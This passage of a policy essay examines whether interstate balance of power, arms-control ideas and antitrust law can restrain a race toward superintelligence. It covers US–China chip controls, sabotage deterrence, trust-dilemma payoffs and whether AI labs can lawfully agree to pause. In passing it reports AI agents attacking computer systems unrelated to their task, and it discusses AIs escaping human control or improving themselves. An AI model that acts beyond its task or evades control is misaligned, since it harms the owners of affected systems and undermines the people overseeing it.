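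Even those records would lack a comparison group like New York's fleet stations, which did the same work as the other garages but had no customers to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to people who can switch to another model.

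## Does a balance of power among states restrain them or drive an arms race?

A developer that breaks its promises may face a court, a regulator or customers who leave. No higher authority can hold the United States or China to account in that way, so much of the restraint on either has to come from the other. Diplomats have long relied on a balance of power, which means either a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the rest or the policy of maintaining that distribution.

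### Do states unite against the strongest?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard modern explanation of the balance of power in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states, so each has to look after its own survival. If one state grows much stronger than the others, they would be helpless if it turned against them, even if it means no harm now. Waltz therefore expected them to resist it by building up their own strength or forming alliances. They can create a balance without valuing it, just as Madison's officeholders could protect liberty without caring about it.

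If the strongest state leads in AI, a rival that tries to check it by building up its own strength has to develop AI faster, which adds to the race. Alliances can restrain a state without doing this. The Netherlands, for example, doesn't need an AI industry to restrain a much larger country, because it can refuse to let ASML sell that country chipmaking machines.

Waltz claimed that dominance had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But in *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) pointed out that almost all the evidence came from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it. They worked with a team of historians and political scientists to test the claim elsewhere, including in ancient Assyria, India and China, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia up to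 1900. The team also published the test as an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

The eight case studies are evidence against Waltz's theory. In ancient China, for instance, several strong states competed for centuries until Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. The project also surveyed more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. According to a summary by Oxford University Press (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional because no single power ever dominated it. These figures show that domination by one state is a normal outcome, but not that half of all attempts at balancing failed, because they describe how power was distributed and don't count attempts.

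One reason is that resisting a rising power is a heavy burden, and each threatened state would rather leave it to the others. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory can't survive the evidence. A weak version might, but only by separating the pressures Waltz described from his prediction that a balance will result.

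### The security dilemma

Even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the steps states take to protect themselves make others less secure. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but Britain couldn't have a navy big enough to protect its shipping without also being able to attack other countries' coasts, trade and colonies.

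Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards Persia. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have wasted its money but be no less safe, so the memo favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

Fear of being exploited drives much of the arms racing between states. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that would be destroyed has to act at the first ambiguous sign. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built the bomb first.

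Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell one another's offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell the two apart** | Most dangerous, because precautions look like threats and striking first pays | States alarm one another, but all of them can still be safe |
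| **States can tell the two apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors have an opening | Safest |

AI clearly belongs in the top row, because the same model can find a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and a data centre looks much the same whether it serves a bank or an army. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Their collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, was commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. If that worked, it would move AI down a row.

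It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. James Fearon, another contributor, expects it to favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better sensors and weapons. AI could favour attackers in biological warfare, where designing a new pathogen may be easier than protecting a whole population from it. A government may also be just as tempted to strike first if it wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon.

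Uncertainty might therefore be more dangerous than AI's actual abilities. Sarah Kreps argues that the worst period would be a long approach to AGI in which nobody knew how far the others had got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but states that think they are in a race have strong reasons for secrecy.

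### What the nuclear arms race did

The nuclear arms race is the best historical example of a rivalry that both restrained and endangered states. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later. Both countries then built forces that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities.

This made conquest between nuclear powers extremely unattractive. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little population and wealth now matter to a nuclear state's security. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it.

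But mistakes also helped drive the arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs taken by 1961 showed only a handful, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, while Soviet leaders, who knew they were behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

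Accidents came close to causing disasters that neither government wanted. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to detonate. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning system, and officers briefly saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. No such accident has caused a nuclear war, but a single history is too little evidence to show that the risk was small.

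The first treaties to limit long-range missiles and the defences against them came only in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Jervis's argument helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the ABM Treaty. A shield over one country's cities would let it attack without fear of retaliation, so each side became safer by leaving itself exposed. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and Fearon thinks this probably contributed to Russia's development of a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

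The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. Such deep cuts were possible partly because a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from another thousand warheads. For AI, nobody has identified a level at which being behind stops mattering. Inspectors also can't count AI capabilities the way they could count missiles. A developer could lose control of an AI system while still building it, whereas a missile is mainly dangerous when someone launches it.

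### What Washington and Beijing have done

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials presented this as a defensive step to keep the chips out of China's weapons programmes. But the same chips train medical and commercial models, so Chinese leaders could easily see the policy as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. China had already wanted its own chip industry, and the restrictions made the need more urgent.

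Brundage cites a 2025 news report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases full of hard drives abroad to get around the restrictions. In December 2025, President Trump loosened them by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently tried to win a race. The deal also shows that a national rivalry doesn't give everyone in a country the same interests, since Nvidia earns money by selling to both sides.

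On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

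The draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, and how much simpler it becomes will matter outside China too. If Beijing kept its best open-weight models at home, American AI companies would face less competition for routine work. The rivalry between the two governments would then weaken a check on those companies.

In the United States, competition with China has become a standard argument against slowing down AI development. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called in August 2026 for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The next month, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Zuckerberg's view suits Meta's interests. Rendall and colleagues compare such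 lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat.

China may not be racing in the way this argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements or actions suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), mentions evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. China's public behaviour can't settle the question, since a government might hide such a project, but satellites could see the enormous data centres it would need. A bigger worry is that American talk of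 a race could persuade China to join one, as mutual fear drew both sides into one in the 1950s.

The two governments have talked, with modest results. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is valuable, but it covers one use of AI and doesn't limit how fast either country develops it. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described including Chinese experts in existing safety forums as "an important first step".

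### Would the threat of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

The boldest claim that rivalry between states checks AI power comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (of Meta). They argue that no great power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would steal the project's secrets, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

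Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that it already exists and that governments should make it more stable. For example, states could tell one another what would provoke an attack, and they could build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

The proposal has an advantage over ordinary arms control because it doesn't require trust. A state only has to believe that its rival is watching and can do serious damage. But there are several reasons to doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence.

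Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger because, false alarms aside, a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. No comparable event marks when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and AI capabilities are hard to measure, even for the developer. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but attacking earlier would mean starting a conflict over a project that looked harmless.

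Sabotage might also achieve little. A cyberattack could ruin a training run without destroying the chips or the knowledge needed to start another. Physical strikes would do more lasting damage, but the likely targets are in countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, so a government might take a similar risk if it saw an AI rapidly improving itself.

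The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. A state that expects an attack has good reason to hide, harden and disperse its data centres, and perhaps to finish before anyone attacks. Karl Mueller, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and concealment among the ways to deter an attack on an AI project. These measures may well work, but they make it harder for the rival to tell how advanced the project is, which gives it more reason to fear the worst.

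Brundage would reserve force for extreme cases and tie it to agreed safety standards, which rivals could verify. A state would then know in advance what it must not do. That seems more stable than leaving each government to decide when a rival has gone too far, but it brings back the problem of reaching and verifying an agreement.

### A trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption but argues that it is a strong reason not to race.

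If superintelligence could defeat any army, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. If their spies could steal the project's results, the United States would gain no lasting lead, and if they couldn't, China and Russia would have more reason to use force. An AI that could defeat any army would also cause a catastrophe if it escaped human control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would gain as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which is the concentration of power that the race's supporters wanted to prevent.

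Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs mirror these.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 in a trust dilemma, 12 in a prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

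Everything depends on the bottom left cell, which shows whether a state that expects restraint gains by racing.

A state doesn't have to trust its rival completely for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections and satellites could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

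That result relies on the generous assumption that being left behind is only one point worse than a race. If the table scored being at a rival's mercy at −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Jervis had identified this harm as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and people who want to race tend to think it is enormous. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race might end in war or extinction, which would be at least as bad. But this would restrain governments only if they believed it, and the table doesn't show whether they do.

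Their example shows how a cautious state could still choose to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as disastrous. A government that cares only about its survival will go ahead. An agreement would change its mind only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

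Abraham and colleagues express the same question as a formula. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, its chance rises to 70%, which is worth an extra 0.2 × 80 = 16. Speeding up also creates a risk of disaster for both countries. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each values avoiding that risk at less than 16, and in a trust dilemma if each values it at more.

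In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems far off, if the countries do better in the meantime by being careful together than by racing together. As AGI gets closer, cheating becomes more tempting and the countries have less future cooperation to lose. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms, the best time to agree is early, before the danger feels urgent.

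Katzke and Futerman use a framework that Vaynman and Volpe published in 2023 to assess whether either country could check that the other was holding back. Under this framework, arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology isn't woven into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need huge and recognisable data centres. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe were much less optimistic, arguing that verifying limits on AI would mean prying into each country's military and economic secrets.

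The industry's development favours Vaynman and Volpe's view. Commercial companies now build the most capable models, sell them to ordinary businesses and supply some to the military. An inspector can spot a large data centre in satellite images but can't tell from them whether it is training the next model or answering customers' questions.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse than a race?

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but think the United States has to race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because the regime would no longer depend on soldiers, police or officials who might refuse orders. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, since the United States could use part of that lead for safety research and then negotiate from a position of strength. Amodei wrote the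 same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

The fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, and critics of racing mostly share it, but Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan for the United States to pull ahead. It depends on China letting the United States gain a lead without attacking, and then either accepting American terms or losing with bearable harm. It also depends on an American government using that lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

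Fearon also weakens the case for racing by arguing that even a large lead in AI would probably not let China disarm the United States, because thousands of untested steps in the attack would have to go right the first time. A threatened country could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or hide weapons elsewhere. An American government that believed this could tolerate being behind for a while, as opponents of the crash hydrogen bomb programme thought the United States could. But a lead might help China seize Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and makes most of the world's advanced chips. Fearon also has no considered view on whether an AI might escape control, so the argument covers only what a human enemy could do with one.

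Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about controlling AI, even with China, since no country benefits when a rival loses control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The analogy is imperfect because some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't help anyone build a bigger one. Another complication is that developers in Gan's model of the AI race respond to better safety by going faster.

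Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that a single decision-maker could choose how to use the American lead. A lead of some months over China might allow enough time for useful safety work. But the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so a company that slowed down to do that work would fall behind its American rivals before China caught up.

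## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

A developer that won't slow down alone might slow down if its rivals promised to as well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why American antitrust law may forbid the companies from making that promise to one another.

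### What antitrust law forbids

The obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements "in restraint of trade". Unlike Section 2, it applies even to companies that have no monopoly and aren't seeking one.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably apply this rule if two developers shared a method for finding hidden faults in their models. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", which means courts won't consider any justification for them.

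Agreements to restrict output usually belong in the per se category because they have the same effect as fixing a price. Suppose customers will buy 80 units of a product at a price of 20, but only 40 at a price of 60. If the sellers agree to supply only 40 units, they can charge 60 without discussing prices.

A joint pause resembles a cartel because competitors would agree not to develop or release products that customers want. Unlike an ordinary cartel, it might lower current prices, because a pause in training would free computing power to serve people who use today's models. But customers would wait longer for better models, and antitrust law protects competition to improve products as well as competition on price.

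In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without weighing the justifications for them. It made an exception for the NCAA, the association that runs American college sports, because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some limits. The Court weighed the NCAA's justifications for limiting televised football games and still ruled against it. AI developers would find it harder to get a court to weigh their justifications, since each can build models without the others' cooperation.

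The companies' obvious defence is that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a judge couldn't decide otherwise for one profession. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

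This ruling makes common safety standards easier to defend than a pause. Developers that agreed on how to test a model could argue that the results help customers compare products, and so improve competition. To defend an agreement to release fewer models, they would have to argue that competition itself was the danger, as the engineers did. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who weren't customers. But a bridge collapse can also harm people who never hired the engineer, so the developers would have to rely mainly on the scale of the harm.

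### A pause by choice, by contract or by auditor

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed pausing scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of the scheme.

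If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But then no developer can count on the others to pause. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

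A contract between the developers would give them more assurance that their rivals would slow down, but it would also carry much more legal risk. They would be promising one another to supply less, so a court could declare the contract illegal without considering its effect on safety.

In the auditor-run version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend because the developers make no direct promises to one another. But if developer A's model fails a test and the auditor tells developer B to stop, A's failure still reduces B's output.

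Competitors can be found to have conspired even if each deals only with a middleman. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent several film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, even without proof that they had discussed the plan with one another, because each went along with it knowing that the others had received the same request.

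An agreement to pause that developers can trust is also easy to prove in court. In an assurance game, each developer holds back only if it is confident that the others will, so the agreement needs a clear commitment, notices when a model fails, inspections and some penalty for cheating. Members of an ordinary cartel hide such arrangements, and prosecutors have to piece them together from prices and phone records. Developers who wanted a credible pause would have to write down most of what a plaintiff needs. A vaguer understanding would be harder to prove but would give each developer less reason to trust the others.

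### From the July statement to the September essay

When the staff statement about competitive pressure made the developers' dilemma public in July 2026, some senators were already working on the obstacle posed by antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The effort is associated with Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. It became more important in September, when the companies still had no exemption.

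On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

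Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 that had changed, and he argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

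Only the second step raises the problem of a cartel. According to Huamani, Amodei asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not cover the whole plan. It would let developers compare dangers and methods, but they might still break the law by agreeing to train or release models more slowly.

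Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Acting alone is legally safer, because a company can improve its own safety practices without anyone's agreement. It also leaves OpenAI free to decide how far to slow down.

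The administration was much less receptive. FTC chairman Ferguson was suspicious of companies that ask for exemptions, and on September 29 President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". The United States and China had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

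### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers who sued on September 18 pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying users across the country. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies coordinated largely on September 12, through Amodei's essay and the replies to it.

The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and public approval of a proposal is weak evidence of that. Altman's reply didn't commit OpenAI to any particular pace. Competitors are also allowed to make the same decision independently. But the evidence could become stronger, as the 1939 cinema case shows, if the companies all slowed down in the months after the essay. A plaintiff could then present the essay as an invitation and the slowdown as its acceptance. Even a lawsuit that fails may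 make a company's lawyers nervous about pauses that coincide with a rival's.

A successful lawsuit could be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Each would lose $1 a month, or $240 million a year in total. With triple damages, the companies would owe $720 million. Business customers could claim far more. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 5% loss would be $3.4 billion a year, or $10.2 billion when tripled.

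Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. American law largely protects joint lobbying in any case, so the companies can campaign together for a limit on the pace of AI development that they couldn't lawfully set themselves.

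### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, Trump and technology industry leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing".

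Under the accord, each company promises to set up strong internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check whether they work. A committee of its board must review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord allows for these steps to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

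The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so every company remains free to race. These omissions probably also keep the accord from violating Section 1, since a company that submits to an audit has not promised its competitors that it will supply less.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the danger would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

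Trump also said that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals with the expertise to recognise a dangerous practice and a motive to report it could usefully police each other, but the accord's main arrangements make each company answer to its own auditor and directors. They do not give OpenAI the right to inspect Anthropic, for example, or Google the right to object when Meta ignores a warning.

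Gan's racing model suggests that better safety controls would achieve much less without a common rule on developers' speed. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, about 30% of the reduction possible if there were also a rule on speed. This comparison is generous to the accord, which sets no minimum for safety spending.

The estimate may miss one benefit of audits. In Gan's model, developers choose a constant share of computing power for research and stick to it, so they can't respond to news that a rival has slowed down. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing a rival's progress sooner usually makes restraint easier to sustain. Auditors could help by telling other companies, or the public, how fast each developer was moving. The accord's auditors would have to report to someone besides the board of the company they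 audit.

### From voluntary steps to a proposed law

Amodei's proposals had shifted towards legislation by November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by then and had delayed training its next model. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman had told CNBC in September that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model".

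The companies' apparent agreement on the goal doesn't settle how much they should slow down. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that research should stop as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If developers negotiated a private agreement, they would have to settle this disagreement among themselves, although the result would affect everyone else.

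### Would an antitrust exemption entrench the leaders?

Congress has allowed competitors to cooperate in narrow ways before. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests two existing laws as models. One, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI would let a developer warn its rivals about a dangerous fault, but wouldn't let them all agree to stop work until someone fixed it.

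The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. In the subscription example, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. However, the Act does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, expire after a set time and are open to review. The exception might apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a new dangerous capability.

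Critics fear that the leading companies would use an exemption to protect their position. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse. That may be unfair to some of the people making it, but a slowdown would benefit the leaders financially, because they would spend less on training and could keep selling their current models for longer before a rival made them obsolete.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on which companies it restricts. Suppose the leaders score 174 on Epoch AI's index and a challenger scores 160. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the challenger is a year behind. If only the leaders stop for six months, the challenger closes half the gap. If everyone must advance at half speed, the gap stays at 14 points and the challenger needs two years instead of one to reach 174. If the limit applies only to models above 174, the challenger can catch up before the limit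 affects it.

A capability threshold is therefore less likely to entrench the leaders than a uniform speed limit. It is also easier to justify as a safety measure, since a challenger that repeats what others have already done adds less new danger. But it lets more companies reach the threshold, and a breakthrough by one of them could put pressure on many rivals at once.

An antitrust exemption would be especially dangerous if the companies could punish outsiders. Google rents computing power to other developers, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them. If such suppliers could jointly refuse to serve any developer that rejected the agreed limits, they would decide who could compete. An exemption would have to prohibit such boycotts and any discussion of prices or customers.

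The case for exempting the exchange of safety information from antitrust law is fairly strong, because a developer that learns why a rival's agents escaped can fix its own systems without reducing what it sells. The case is weaker for a privately negotiated limit on development speed, since the companies that benefit from the limit would also decide how strict it should be and when it should end.

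### Guidance, outside evaluators or a law for everyone

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Ferguson, who is now suspicious of an exemption, dissented. The agencies have since asked the public for views on new guidelines, and some respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. Companies can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department gives guidance on a specific proposal.

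Antitrust guidance from federal agencies would help most with modest forms of cooperation, such as testing one another's unreleased models. It would help less with a pause, because customers and state attorneys general can sue even if the agencies approve, so a company's lawyers would still have to consider how a judge might rule years later.

Outside evaluators are useful under any of these arrangements. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could watch a developer's training processes as well as its finished models, so they could detect an acceleration before the public sees a new product. A developer can let evaluators in without promising its rivals anything. But evaluators with no legal powers can only report what they find, and a developer that hires them can usually decline to renew their contract.

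| Option | Who has to comply? | Can it limit speed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidance** | Nobody | Only indirectly, by making some agreements less risky | Private and state lawsuits remain possible |
| **Outside evaluators** | Companies that admit them | No, but they can verify a limit | No power to stop a developer |
| **Narrow exemption** | Companies that join the agreement | Yes, if it covers output limits | Leaders may write terms that suit themselves |
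| **Statute** | Every developer it covers | Yes | Hard to pass, and doesn't bind foreign developers |

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It could also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is why a common rule is so much more effective than unilateral restraint in Gan's model. And legislators would hear from start-ups, customers and others who would be left out of the companies' negotiations.

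Congress had at least begun to consider stronger rules by the time of the accord. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

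A duty of care or a power to block models could stop a dangerous release without limiting how fast developers build the next model in private. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so the public could lose existing disclosure rules in exchange for federal powers that an administration might choose not to use. That is a realistic concern because Trump has promised not to restrict AI.

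Even a strict American law might not provide enough time. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would use up that lead unless export controls slowed Chinese developers or China also agreed to slow down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead could cover. If so, American companies that solved their antitrust problem would still need help from the Chinese government, which American courts can't bind.

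## Would one AI project be safer than several rivals?

A government that couldn't get rival developers to agree on a pace could end the race between them by merging them or closing all but the leader. The remaining project could test each model as long as it liked without losing ground to a competitor at home. But there would also be no competitor at home to resist it, and AI may also weaken a much older check on powerful people, their need for other people's help.

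### When rulers no longer need people

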